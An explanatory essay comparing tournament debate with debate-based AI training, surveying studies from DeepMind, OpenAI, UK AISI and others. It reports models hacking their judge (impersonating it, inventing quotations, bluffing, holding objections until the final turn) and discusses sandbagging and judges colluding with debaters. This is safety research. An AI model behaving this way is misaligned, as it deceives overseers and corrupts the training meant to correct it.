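In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile in numerical order during the day, and the secretary always types whichever is on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed in the afternoon. Alice reasoned that each of the first seven letters might or might not still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possibilities, but this assumed that letter 9 would always come next.

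But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of *k* + 1 places or be missing. Adding all the cases gives 704. Alice didn't check its assumption, and filled the rest of the solution with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win." The judge repeated Alice's argument and accepted 128.

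The judge's explanations also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500, and became more superficial. Since the judge never changed, something about Alice's writing must have caused this. Tournament debaters also tell the judge that they have already won, but a human judge would probably notice a speaker pretending to be the judge.

Alice didn't develop these habits when it trained with Bob, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Two simpler remedies did worse than training Alice with only the judge. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster judge hacking, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

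### What Bob learned

Some of Bob's critiques were the kind that supporters of debate hope for. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and answered about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. Bob explained in under 100 words that no numbers allowed by the problem could produce Alice's value, and the judge ruled against Alice. A judge who only asked whether the answer looked reasonable would probably have accepted it, because it was so close.

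Bob also attacked correct solutions. The researchers had instructed it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm that a solution was right when it found no important flaw. Bob often did this early in training but rarely did later. It behaved the same way when the researchers instead told it to make the strongest case against Alice.

The reward explains why. If Bob concedes and all eight votes go to Alice, Bob earns nothing. If Bob complains that the problem doesn't specify whether the numbers are real or complex, and wins one vote, it earns 0.125. Kenton and colleagues found that such quibbles rarely won a majority but occasionally won a few votes, so they were still worth trying, like the time-wasting arguments in policy debate.

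Rewards also outweighed instructions to be dishonest. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution. With training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy rose to about the usual peak, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

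In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that the transcripts were disappointing. Bob pointed out specific mistakes, but it also used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge rule against Alice because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". If these additions won votes, they did so by judge hacking, because they contain no mathematics.

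Bob argued less honestly when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. This easily swayed the judge, even though it had access to the solution. Bob faced no penalty for inventing quotations, which tournament rules punish.

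When Alice could reply to Bob, the weakened judge's decisions depended more on the mathematics, and Alice became nearly as accurate as it was with the better judge and no rebuttal. However, Alice's rebuttals filled up with bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob.

In a separate 2026 experiment with a different model and easier mathematics, the critic had the last word. It learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Competitive debaters gain a similar advantage when they wait until the rebuttals to explain an argument.

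### Why Bob needed a word limit

Debate worked at Google DeepMind only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed during these runs, but don't say by how much.

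The collapse makes sense given how the training works. Suppose the judge normally gives a correct solution seven of eight votes and a wrong one only two. Training on that difference pushes the model toward correct solutions. If Bob wins every vote whatever Alice writes, her correct and wrong solutions both earn zero, so the training no longer rewards her for being right.

The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, but left Bob's private reasoning unlimited. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. A policy debater speaking at 300 words a minute could read 150 words in 30 seconds.

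Bob's long critiques resemble spreading, which can win a debate by leaving the other side too little time to answer. But Alice had no chance to answer Bob at all, so the length of his critiques must have affected the judge directly.

Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues accept that the limit may have kept Bob from making useful criticisms as well as empty ones. They still think that, with current models and rules, debate training will normally lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters.

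Judge hacking doesn't always ruin the training. In the separate experiment where the critic had the last word, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. Correct solutions presumably still won somewhat more often than wrong ones, which was enough for the solver to learn from.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are also less worried by Bob's conduct than a debate coach would be. They would keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. Bob's job is to challenge that answer as hard as possible, and they say Bob could lie without breaking the protocol. This defence is reasonable when the challenge makes Alice more accurate, as it did here, but it fails if Bob's tricks work so well that Alice's answer no longer affects the result.

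### Why tricks are easier to learn than mathematics

Kenton and colleagues trained Bob in two further ways, this time using the answer key, to find out whether it argued badly because it couldn't recognise correct solutions. Bob learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict.

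So a debater may identify the truth and still struggle to convince the judge of it. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or that the judge was resistant to changing its verdict. Either way, this result counts somewhat against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because that hope also depends on how well the judge responds to a sound refutation.

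Repeating the training with only 20% of the problems produced a result that may help explain why judge hacking spreads so easily. The model trained with the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the model trained to please the judge lost less of its ability to do so. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses whatever the problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A method for counting letters on a pile is little use in geometry, but a model can confidently claim in any solution that Bob has found no flaws, much as debaters can reuse a kritik.

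### Does the critic have to be trained?

If the critic learns most of the bad habits, it might be better not to train it. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues kept their critics fixed and found that Alice did no better than without a critic.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different conclusion without training any models. In its 2026 experiments, a model wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, acting as judge, scored every combination. The researchers calculated what would happen if the solver drew several solutions at random and submitted the one the judge liked best. Drawing more solutions imitates stronger training to please the judge, because it makes the judge's favourite among the 50 more likely to be submitted. The chance is 2% with one draw and 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, with ten.

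Without a critic, choosing solutions to programming problems this way made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding an ordinary, untrained critic removed this effect. Also choosing the most damaging critiques made no clear difference to accuracy. Letting the solver reply helped with programming and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

These results come from only 28 problems. Choosing among 50 existing solutions also can't produce a trick that the model would almost never try by itself, and Alice's impersonations of the judge may have been such a trick. An untrained critic may be good enough until the solver has been trained enough to find ways around it.

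### A more hopeful result from 2024

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had earlier found that better debaters could lead to better verdicts. Two copies of a small language model debated a question about a short story. One was assigned to defend the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, which made the debates closer to a tournament. The judge could read only the passages the debaters chose to quote.

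Each debater gave two speeches and wrote its opening speech without seeing the other's. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on earlier human judgments. The researchers rewarded each debater according to the judge's confidence in its side, so the training needed no answer key. The judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher after the debaters had been trained to win.

The researchers also trained a "consultant", a single model that argued for one answer with no opponent. Consultants argued for the right answer only half the time, but before the judge received extra training, it agreed with them in 72% of cases. Even after that training, the judge's verdicts didn't become more accurate as consultants practiced persuading it.

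Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant seems to have come from letting the judge hear both sides. When the judge read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, it was nearly as accurate as in the debates. But its accuracy didn't improve as the consultants became more persuasive, which suggests that training is more useful when debaters have to answer an opponent.

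Arnesen and colleagues measured whether the judge chose the right answer, while Kenton and colleagues mainly measured whether Alice gave a right answer. Arnesen and colleagues' 2024 result is therefore more relevant to the question about tournaments, since it shows that debaters can get better at winning while the judge gets more accurate. But the debaters were small models with only two speeches each, and more training might have taught them to exploit the judge.

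### A protocol the models couldn't learn

Some researchers have tried to prevent bad tactics by changing the structure of the debate. In one such tactic, a debater breaks a false claim into smaller claims and hides the mistake in one that nobody can check in a reasonable time. This is a more extreme version of policy debaters' use of arguments that are quick to make but hard to refute.

Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and two colleagues proposed in 2025, is supposed to remove the incentive for this. For example, a "prover" that claims a family in a story is travelling to settle a new planet might divide this into two claims, that the family plans to stay and that the planet has no inhabitants. The "estimator" gives each a probability of being true, such as 90% and 50%. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong and divides it further. They continue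 until a claim is simple enough for a reliable judge to check. In theory, a dishonest prover can't gain from confusing arguments if the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

Guan and Hou (2026) tested this in *When Debate Fails*, using small language models and questions about long reading passages. They rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers, and penalized the estimator by the square of its error. For example, giving a true claim a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.01, while giving it 0.5 incurs 0.25.

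Neither model learned much. The prover behaved almost exactly as it had before training, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements mostly show that the models failed to learn anything. They never tested whether provers used confusing arguments, and they say the results don't refute the theory. Their main experiment used a model with only one billion parameters, though a version with eight billion did no better after 120 rounds of training over four days. So the experiment shows that good incentives are not enough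 if the debaters can't learn to respond to them, but larger models might do better.

### Do similar tactics work on people?

Tournament debaters mostly try to persuade people, so it matters whether human judges are also vulnerable to AI debaters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Brown University with debates modelled partly on Public Forum and Lincoln-Douglas.

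The debates used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence, and neither was allowed to invent facts. Each described the case, made its accusation, and then answered the other side.

The researchers wrote an ordinary version of each debate, then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four manipulative styles, which relied on early impressions, extra length, professional-sounding jargon or logical fallacies. They used each style for the side accusing the culprit in some debates and for the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. They wrote two versions of every combination, which made 68 dialogues in total.

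The analysis covered 369 participants, who each read one dialogue and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right. The styles moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If participants would otherwise have split evenly, a debater using one of these styles would win about 59% of the time.

The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Only about 80 people were due to judge each style, so the study was better able to detect an overall effect than the effect of any one style. The longer speeches included an extra reason for the accusation, so any benefit from length may have come partly from that reason.

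Liu and colleagues told the debaters which styles to use, so the study doesn't show that AI systems would discover them in training. The researchers also tested each manipulated dialogue on six language models and kept it only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none the other way. This probably made the effect larger than it would have been for a random attempt at using jargon or fallacies. But training would also favour whichever attempts worked, and it could repeat this selection far more often.

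Only one side at a time could use the styles. If both debaters had used them equally well, the effects might have cancelled out, as the advantage of speaking fast does when both policy teams speed up. The styles would do more damage if they worked better for false claims than for true ones, but the 8.6-point figure combines true and false claims, so we can't tell from it whether they do.

People can learn from AI debates despite these weaknesses. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single AI consultant didn't help. Accuracy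 began below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still low for a choice between two statements, and nobody had trained these debaters to win. Each speech was also limited to 100 words, which left less room for padding. The result shows that people can benefit from hearing AI systems disagree, but not that they would still benefit if the systems were trained to persuade them.

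Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. In one test, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could have been due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also found that the benefit depends on the judge's ability. In their experiments with code, logic and mathematics, debate worked better than a single consultant when the judge was above a certain level.

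## Which lessons carry over to AI debate, and which do not?

Tournament debate offers AI researchers more warnings than rules they can adopt directly. Some of its tactics reappear when AI systems train against a judge, but AI developers can control the judge, the debaters and how the verdict is used in ways that tournament organisers cannot.

### An exchange between former debaters

In May 2026 a former policy debater proposed on LessWrong that AI researchers borrow rules from tournament debate. The post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, responded to the experiment in which a critic learned to agree with a solution at first and denounce it in its final turn. Policy debate already discourages this, because judges ignore new arguments in the rebuttals. The former debater also recommended cross-examination, which lets opponents expose errors and bad citations, and suggested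 running each debate again with the sides swapped. The main argument was that these rules already exist and have been refined for decades.

The author expected such a protocol to be cumbersome and expensive. The author also saw a risk that limiting the length of speeches would lead AI models to compress their arguments, as fast-talking debaters do, into language that no person would normally use.

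David Africa replied that human debate shows more about how AI debate could fail than how to make it work. Africa, the former champion who recalled the fashions for speed and "structural" reasons in British Parliamentary debate, has seen something similar in experiments with AI debaters. Africa was wary of borrowing rules from human debate because extra roles make a protocol harder to analyse mathematically and may weaken self-play. AI models also tend to be too agreeable to argue hard, and training them to act like aggressive debaters might give them bad habits outside debates.

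In Google DeepMind's experiment, the critic received no training in how to be aggressive, but it gradually stopped conceding because conceding brought no reward. Excessive agreement may therefore be a problem mostly at the start of training. This finding doesn't address Africa's worry about where an aggressive habit might spread.

Elasky, a top-50 Lincoln-Douglas debater at school who wrote a textbook on the format and now studies AI debate, sided with Africa. Elasky thinks the most competitive formats have kept hardly any rules except two sides, fixed speech times and an announced topic that debaters often ignore. This is a little harsh, since policy debate also bans fabricated evidence and new arguments in rebuttals, but most other limits do depend on what each judge will tolerate.

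The post's author conceded that the plans and kritiks of policy debate are "ridiculous" and denied wanting AI verdicts to resemble its decisions. But when a rule fails, the author would refine it, while Africa and Elasky would rather work on protocols designed for self-play. The author's most practical suggestion was to test a tournament-style protocol alongside a simpler one, since the value of a rule depends on what debaters learn to do under it.

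An earlier project used tournament experience in the way Africa recommends. *Writeup* (2020), by Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran at OpenAI, in which one person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger warned them that building a case and attacking one are not equally easy, a known problem in policy debate. Policy debate addresses this by letting the affirmative speak last. The team instead had both debaters write at the same time, each building a case and attacking the other's.

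### Where the two settings differ

| | Tournament debate | Training AI by debate |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Almost never | For some tasks, such as mathematics |
| Control over the judge | Judges largely set their own standards | The developer picks the judge and its instructions |
| Opponents | Teams of unequal skill | Often two copies of one model |
| Amount of practice | 5,313 preliminary debates in one college season | 51,200 debates in one small training run |
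| Choice of judge | Teams often rank and strike judges | Debaters have no say |
| What people keep | The verdict | Often only the first answer |

Answer keys are least available for the tasks where developers most need them. Kenton and colleagues hope to use debate for tasks such as writing and open-ended research, which have no key. They suggest checking the results on these tasks with a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in the training. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes another use for known answers, training the judge on them.

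Differences in skill between teams are the strongest influence on tournament results. Self-play removes them, because the debaters are two copies of one model with the same training. Their tasks may still be unequal, as when one has to solve a problem and the other only has to find fault with the solution.

The amount of practice a model can get is more worrying. In the experiment with the critic that spoke last, 100 training steps of 512 debates each cost about $250, the price of a few tournament entries. Those 51,200 debates are almost ten times as many as Hanes counted in a season of college preliminaries. Judge hacking can emerge with much less, as Arcadia Alignment found it in some cases after only choosing the best of ten attempts.

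A tournament judge who falls for a trick in one round may recognise it in a later one, but an AI judge that stays fixed throughout training can fall for it every time. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strongly trained debaters will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else in the process prevents this. Developers can at least replace the judge or rewrite its instructions before the next training run.

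AI debaters can't rank judges, so they can't steer debates towards those who reward the prevailing style. But AI debate could repeat another part of that cycle, in which former competitors become judges. Kenton and colleagues expect current AI systems to act as judges in training the next generation. If a model that has learned to win debates becomes a judge, it may favour the habits it won with.

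### Why a critic saves its best point

The withheld critique shows how much depends on what people retain from a debate. Suppose a solver writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a judge accepts or rejects it. The critic can object early, when the solver can still reply, or in the last speech. The percentages below are invented and assume that a reply can refute a bad objection but can do little about a good one.

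| | Critic objects early | Critic objects in the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a correct solution | 80% | 40% |
| Judge accepts a wrong solution | 20% | 15% |
| Judge is right, if half the solutions are correct | 80% | 62.5% |
| Solver's advantage from being correct | 60 points | 25 points |

Waiting helps the critic whether its objection is good or bad, but it helps more when the objection is bad. The critic's chance of winning rises from 80% to 85% with a good objection to a wrong solution, and from 20% to 60% with a bad objection to a correct one.

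A fall in judging accuracy from 80% to 62.5% would be a disaster for a tournament, which exists to produce verdicts. In AI training, the same fall would cut the solver's advantage for being correct from 60 percentage points to 25, but training would still reward correct answers.

### What the remedies cost

Elasky would adapt policy debate's rule against new arguments by requiring each side to present its whole case at the start. After that, a debater could add an argument only in direct response to something new, and the developer would instruct or train the judge to ignore any other additions. In the example, the critic would have to object early, and the judge would again be right 80% of the time.

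A rule against new arguments late in a debate works only if the judge can tell a new argument from a fuller version of an old one. Tournament debaters evade the rule by saying something vague early and explaining it later, and an AI critic could learn to do the same. The rule also gives a critic a reason to list every objection it can think of at the start, which leads back to spreading. And if the critic notices a fatal mistake late, the judge has to ignore it and may accept a wrong solution. A debate league may tolerate that for fairness, but a developer who wants correct answers has less reason to.

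Another remedy is to have both sides write each speech before seeing the other's, which stops the last speaker from tailoring a speech to the opponent's. This is easy for two AI systems, though two people can't usefully talk at once. But a critic has to read a solution before criticising it, so only later speeches can be simultaneous. Elasky also points out that both sides could still save arguments for the end, leaving the judge to compare two sets of claims that nobody had answered. Elasky would therefore combine simultaneous speeches with the rule about complete cases.

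The most unusual remedy is to let debaters give up a small part of their score to continue the debate. Barnes and Christiano introduced this in *Debate update* (2020) to stop a dishonest debater from raising the same question forever. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up the points. If only one would, that debater loses the points and chooses what to discuss next. If both would, the protocol picks one at random, and if neither would, the debate ends. Elasky suggests using the same system against late surprises.

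Suppose an extra reply carries a 10-point penalty. A solver with a correct solution should use one, because it raises the chance of acceptance from 40% to 80%, but a solver with a wrong solution would gain only five points from the reply and so should not. The judge would then accept 80% of correct solutions and 15% of wrong ones, and would be right 82.5% of the time. A critic with a bad objection would gain nothing by waiting.

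This works only if the deduction for a reply is between five and 40 points, and in practice nobody would know those limits beforehand. Honest solvers stay silent if the deduction is too large, and solvers with wrong answers make useless replies if it is too small. The honest side also loses points for answering a false objection, and the critic may give up points to introduce another surprise. Tournaments could hardly let teams trade points for time, because rounds have to finish on schedule, but a developer can let a few debates run longer than the rest.

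### Why theorists prefer a tree of claims

Debating in whole speeches failed in the OpenAI experiments, even with very capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and drew attention away from the weak parts of their arguments, so the researchers tried making debaters narrow the dispute step by step.

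Theorists have a further reason to avoid whole speeches, and Elasky says many former debaters, including Elasky, were slow to appreciate it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a fairly short route, but the version a person could check may be far too long to write out. If every claim rests on two smaller ones for 20 levels, the argument ends in 1,048,576 claims. In a tree debate, the debaters choose a smaller claim they disagree about, then a disputed part of that claim, and so on, so that after 20 choices the judge has to decide only one claim.

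This can work because a false conclusion must depend on a mistake somewhere, and an honest debater who knows where it is can lead the judge to it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares this to a game of Go, which follows only one of countless possible sequences of moves but still gives evidence about who plays better.

In an example from Barnes and colleagues, one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are five up to 10, and then two between 5 and 10. The false total depends on counting 5 twice, once among the primes up to 5 and again among those "between 5 and 10". The dishonest debater could defend either count by changing what "between" means.

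To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it answers that "between" excludes 5, the range contains only one prime. If it gives conflicting answers, the honest debater can show them to the judge.

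In a policy round, a copy of the speaker who mentioned the "death drive" in passing could say what it meant before anyone had reason to reinterpret it. But questioning copies could make training unstable, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. Barnes and colleagues think the game may have no stable set of best strategies.

### Which tournament failures would remain?

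Spreading would be much less useful in a tree debate. Under the OpenAI rules, each side supports its position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters. The judge decides the debate mainly on the last disputed claim, so a debater gains little by thinking of 20 other arguments.

A better scoring system could also discourage exaggeration. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the exaggerating debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano would instead score debaters on the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. With a logarithmic score, over 100 such claims, exaggerating gains about 0.02 points on each of the 98 true ones and loses about 5.3 on each of the two false ones, a net loss of about 8.6 points. A tournament ballot has no such penalty, which helps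 explain why debaters could turn "often fail" into "fail".

A tree wouldn't remove the rule that unanswered claims count as true. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, and therefore to accept anything both agree on. Policy teams sometimes concede a doubtful claim because it is convenient, and two dishonest AI debaters could do the same. Barnes and colleagues argue that complete honesty can still be the best strategy under this rule, but they worry that a judge who rewards only complete honesty won't help a model become honest gradually.

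Sometimes even an honest debater with plenty of time can't find the mistake in an opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about a huge number that has prime factors, though neither debater knows what they are. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below a certain size and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which.

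In the tree with 1,048,576 final claims and one hidden mistake, a debater who had to guess at every step would find the mistake about once in a million debates. Barnes and Christiano built such arguments, which they call obfuscated arguments, for all the physics questions they were studying. Prover-estimator debate is one attempt to keep debaters from benefiting from them.

Researchers also still use whole speeches. Google DeepMind's judge read all of Alice's solution and Bob's critique, and *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* preferred full transcripts to a tree because they seemed less fragile. In a comment on *Debate update*, Barnes explained that debaters who write out their arguments in full can settle only problems in the class MA, roughly those for which a judge can quickly check a short written proof with some help from random choices. But Barnes also thought that writing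 arguments out in full was close to how people would run debate in practice. Tournament experience is therefore more relevant to present experiments than to the theory behind them.

### What would the judge still have to get right?

In May 2025 UK AISI sketched a "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for AI agents doing AI research inside a company. It sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to make an AI system safe. In the sketch, an AI judge imitates human judges and rules on the claims at the ends of the debate tree's branches.

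The argument assumes that human judges aren't systematically wrong too often, and that the AI judge doesn't systematically differ from them. Random mistakes matter less because they should average out during training. Suppose a judge tosses a coin in 30% of cases and is right in the rest. It accepts 85% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, so correct answers still earn more reward on average. But if the judge accepts any answer containing the word "structural", debaters will learn to use the word whether or not their answers are correct.

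Even expert judges often disagree about which of two teams did better. Such judges might still be good enough for training AI debaters if their mistakes were unrelated. Habits that many judges share are the greater danger, because debaters can discover and exploit them. Random mistakes matter more in tournaments, where a single one can eliminate a good team.

UK AISI would test human judges in trial debates, including some on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. But people who judge mathematics well may be worse at other subjects, and researchers may overlook biases they don't know about. Nobody knows how small the remaining error needs to be. The AI judge could also deliberately misrepresent human views, perhaps by colluding with the debaters, so UK AISI would test whether it is capable of this.

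The sketch covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where UK AISI expects people to be less biased. It leaves out value judgments, and so would leave out most Lincoln-Douglas topics.

Even a judge who is right about every small claim could approve a false conclusion. A debater might use a word in different senses in different branches of the tree, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch wouldn't notice. Questioning copies of the debater would help, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol UK AISI had in mind, doesn't include it. Some true claims that experts recognise from long experience may also have no step-by-step proof.

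That protocol also requires "stability", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the final answer. The argument that a plan would start a trade dispute that escalates to nuclear war fits this requirement poorly, because the decision depends heavily on guesses about how likely each step is.

The debaters must also try to win, which tournament organisers can usually take for granted. An AI system might avoid a winning argument to keep training from reinforcing that behaviour, and the judge can't reward an argument that nobody makes. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to rule this out, and says its safety case isn't strong with current techniques.

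It predicts that good human judgment will be one of the hardest parts to secure. One idea is to let debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to judge badly, much as teams strike judges they consider biased. But a team can also strike a judge because the judge is hard to fool, and a dishonest AI debater would have the same reason to block the claims that people judge best.
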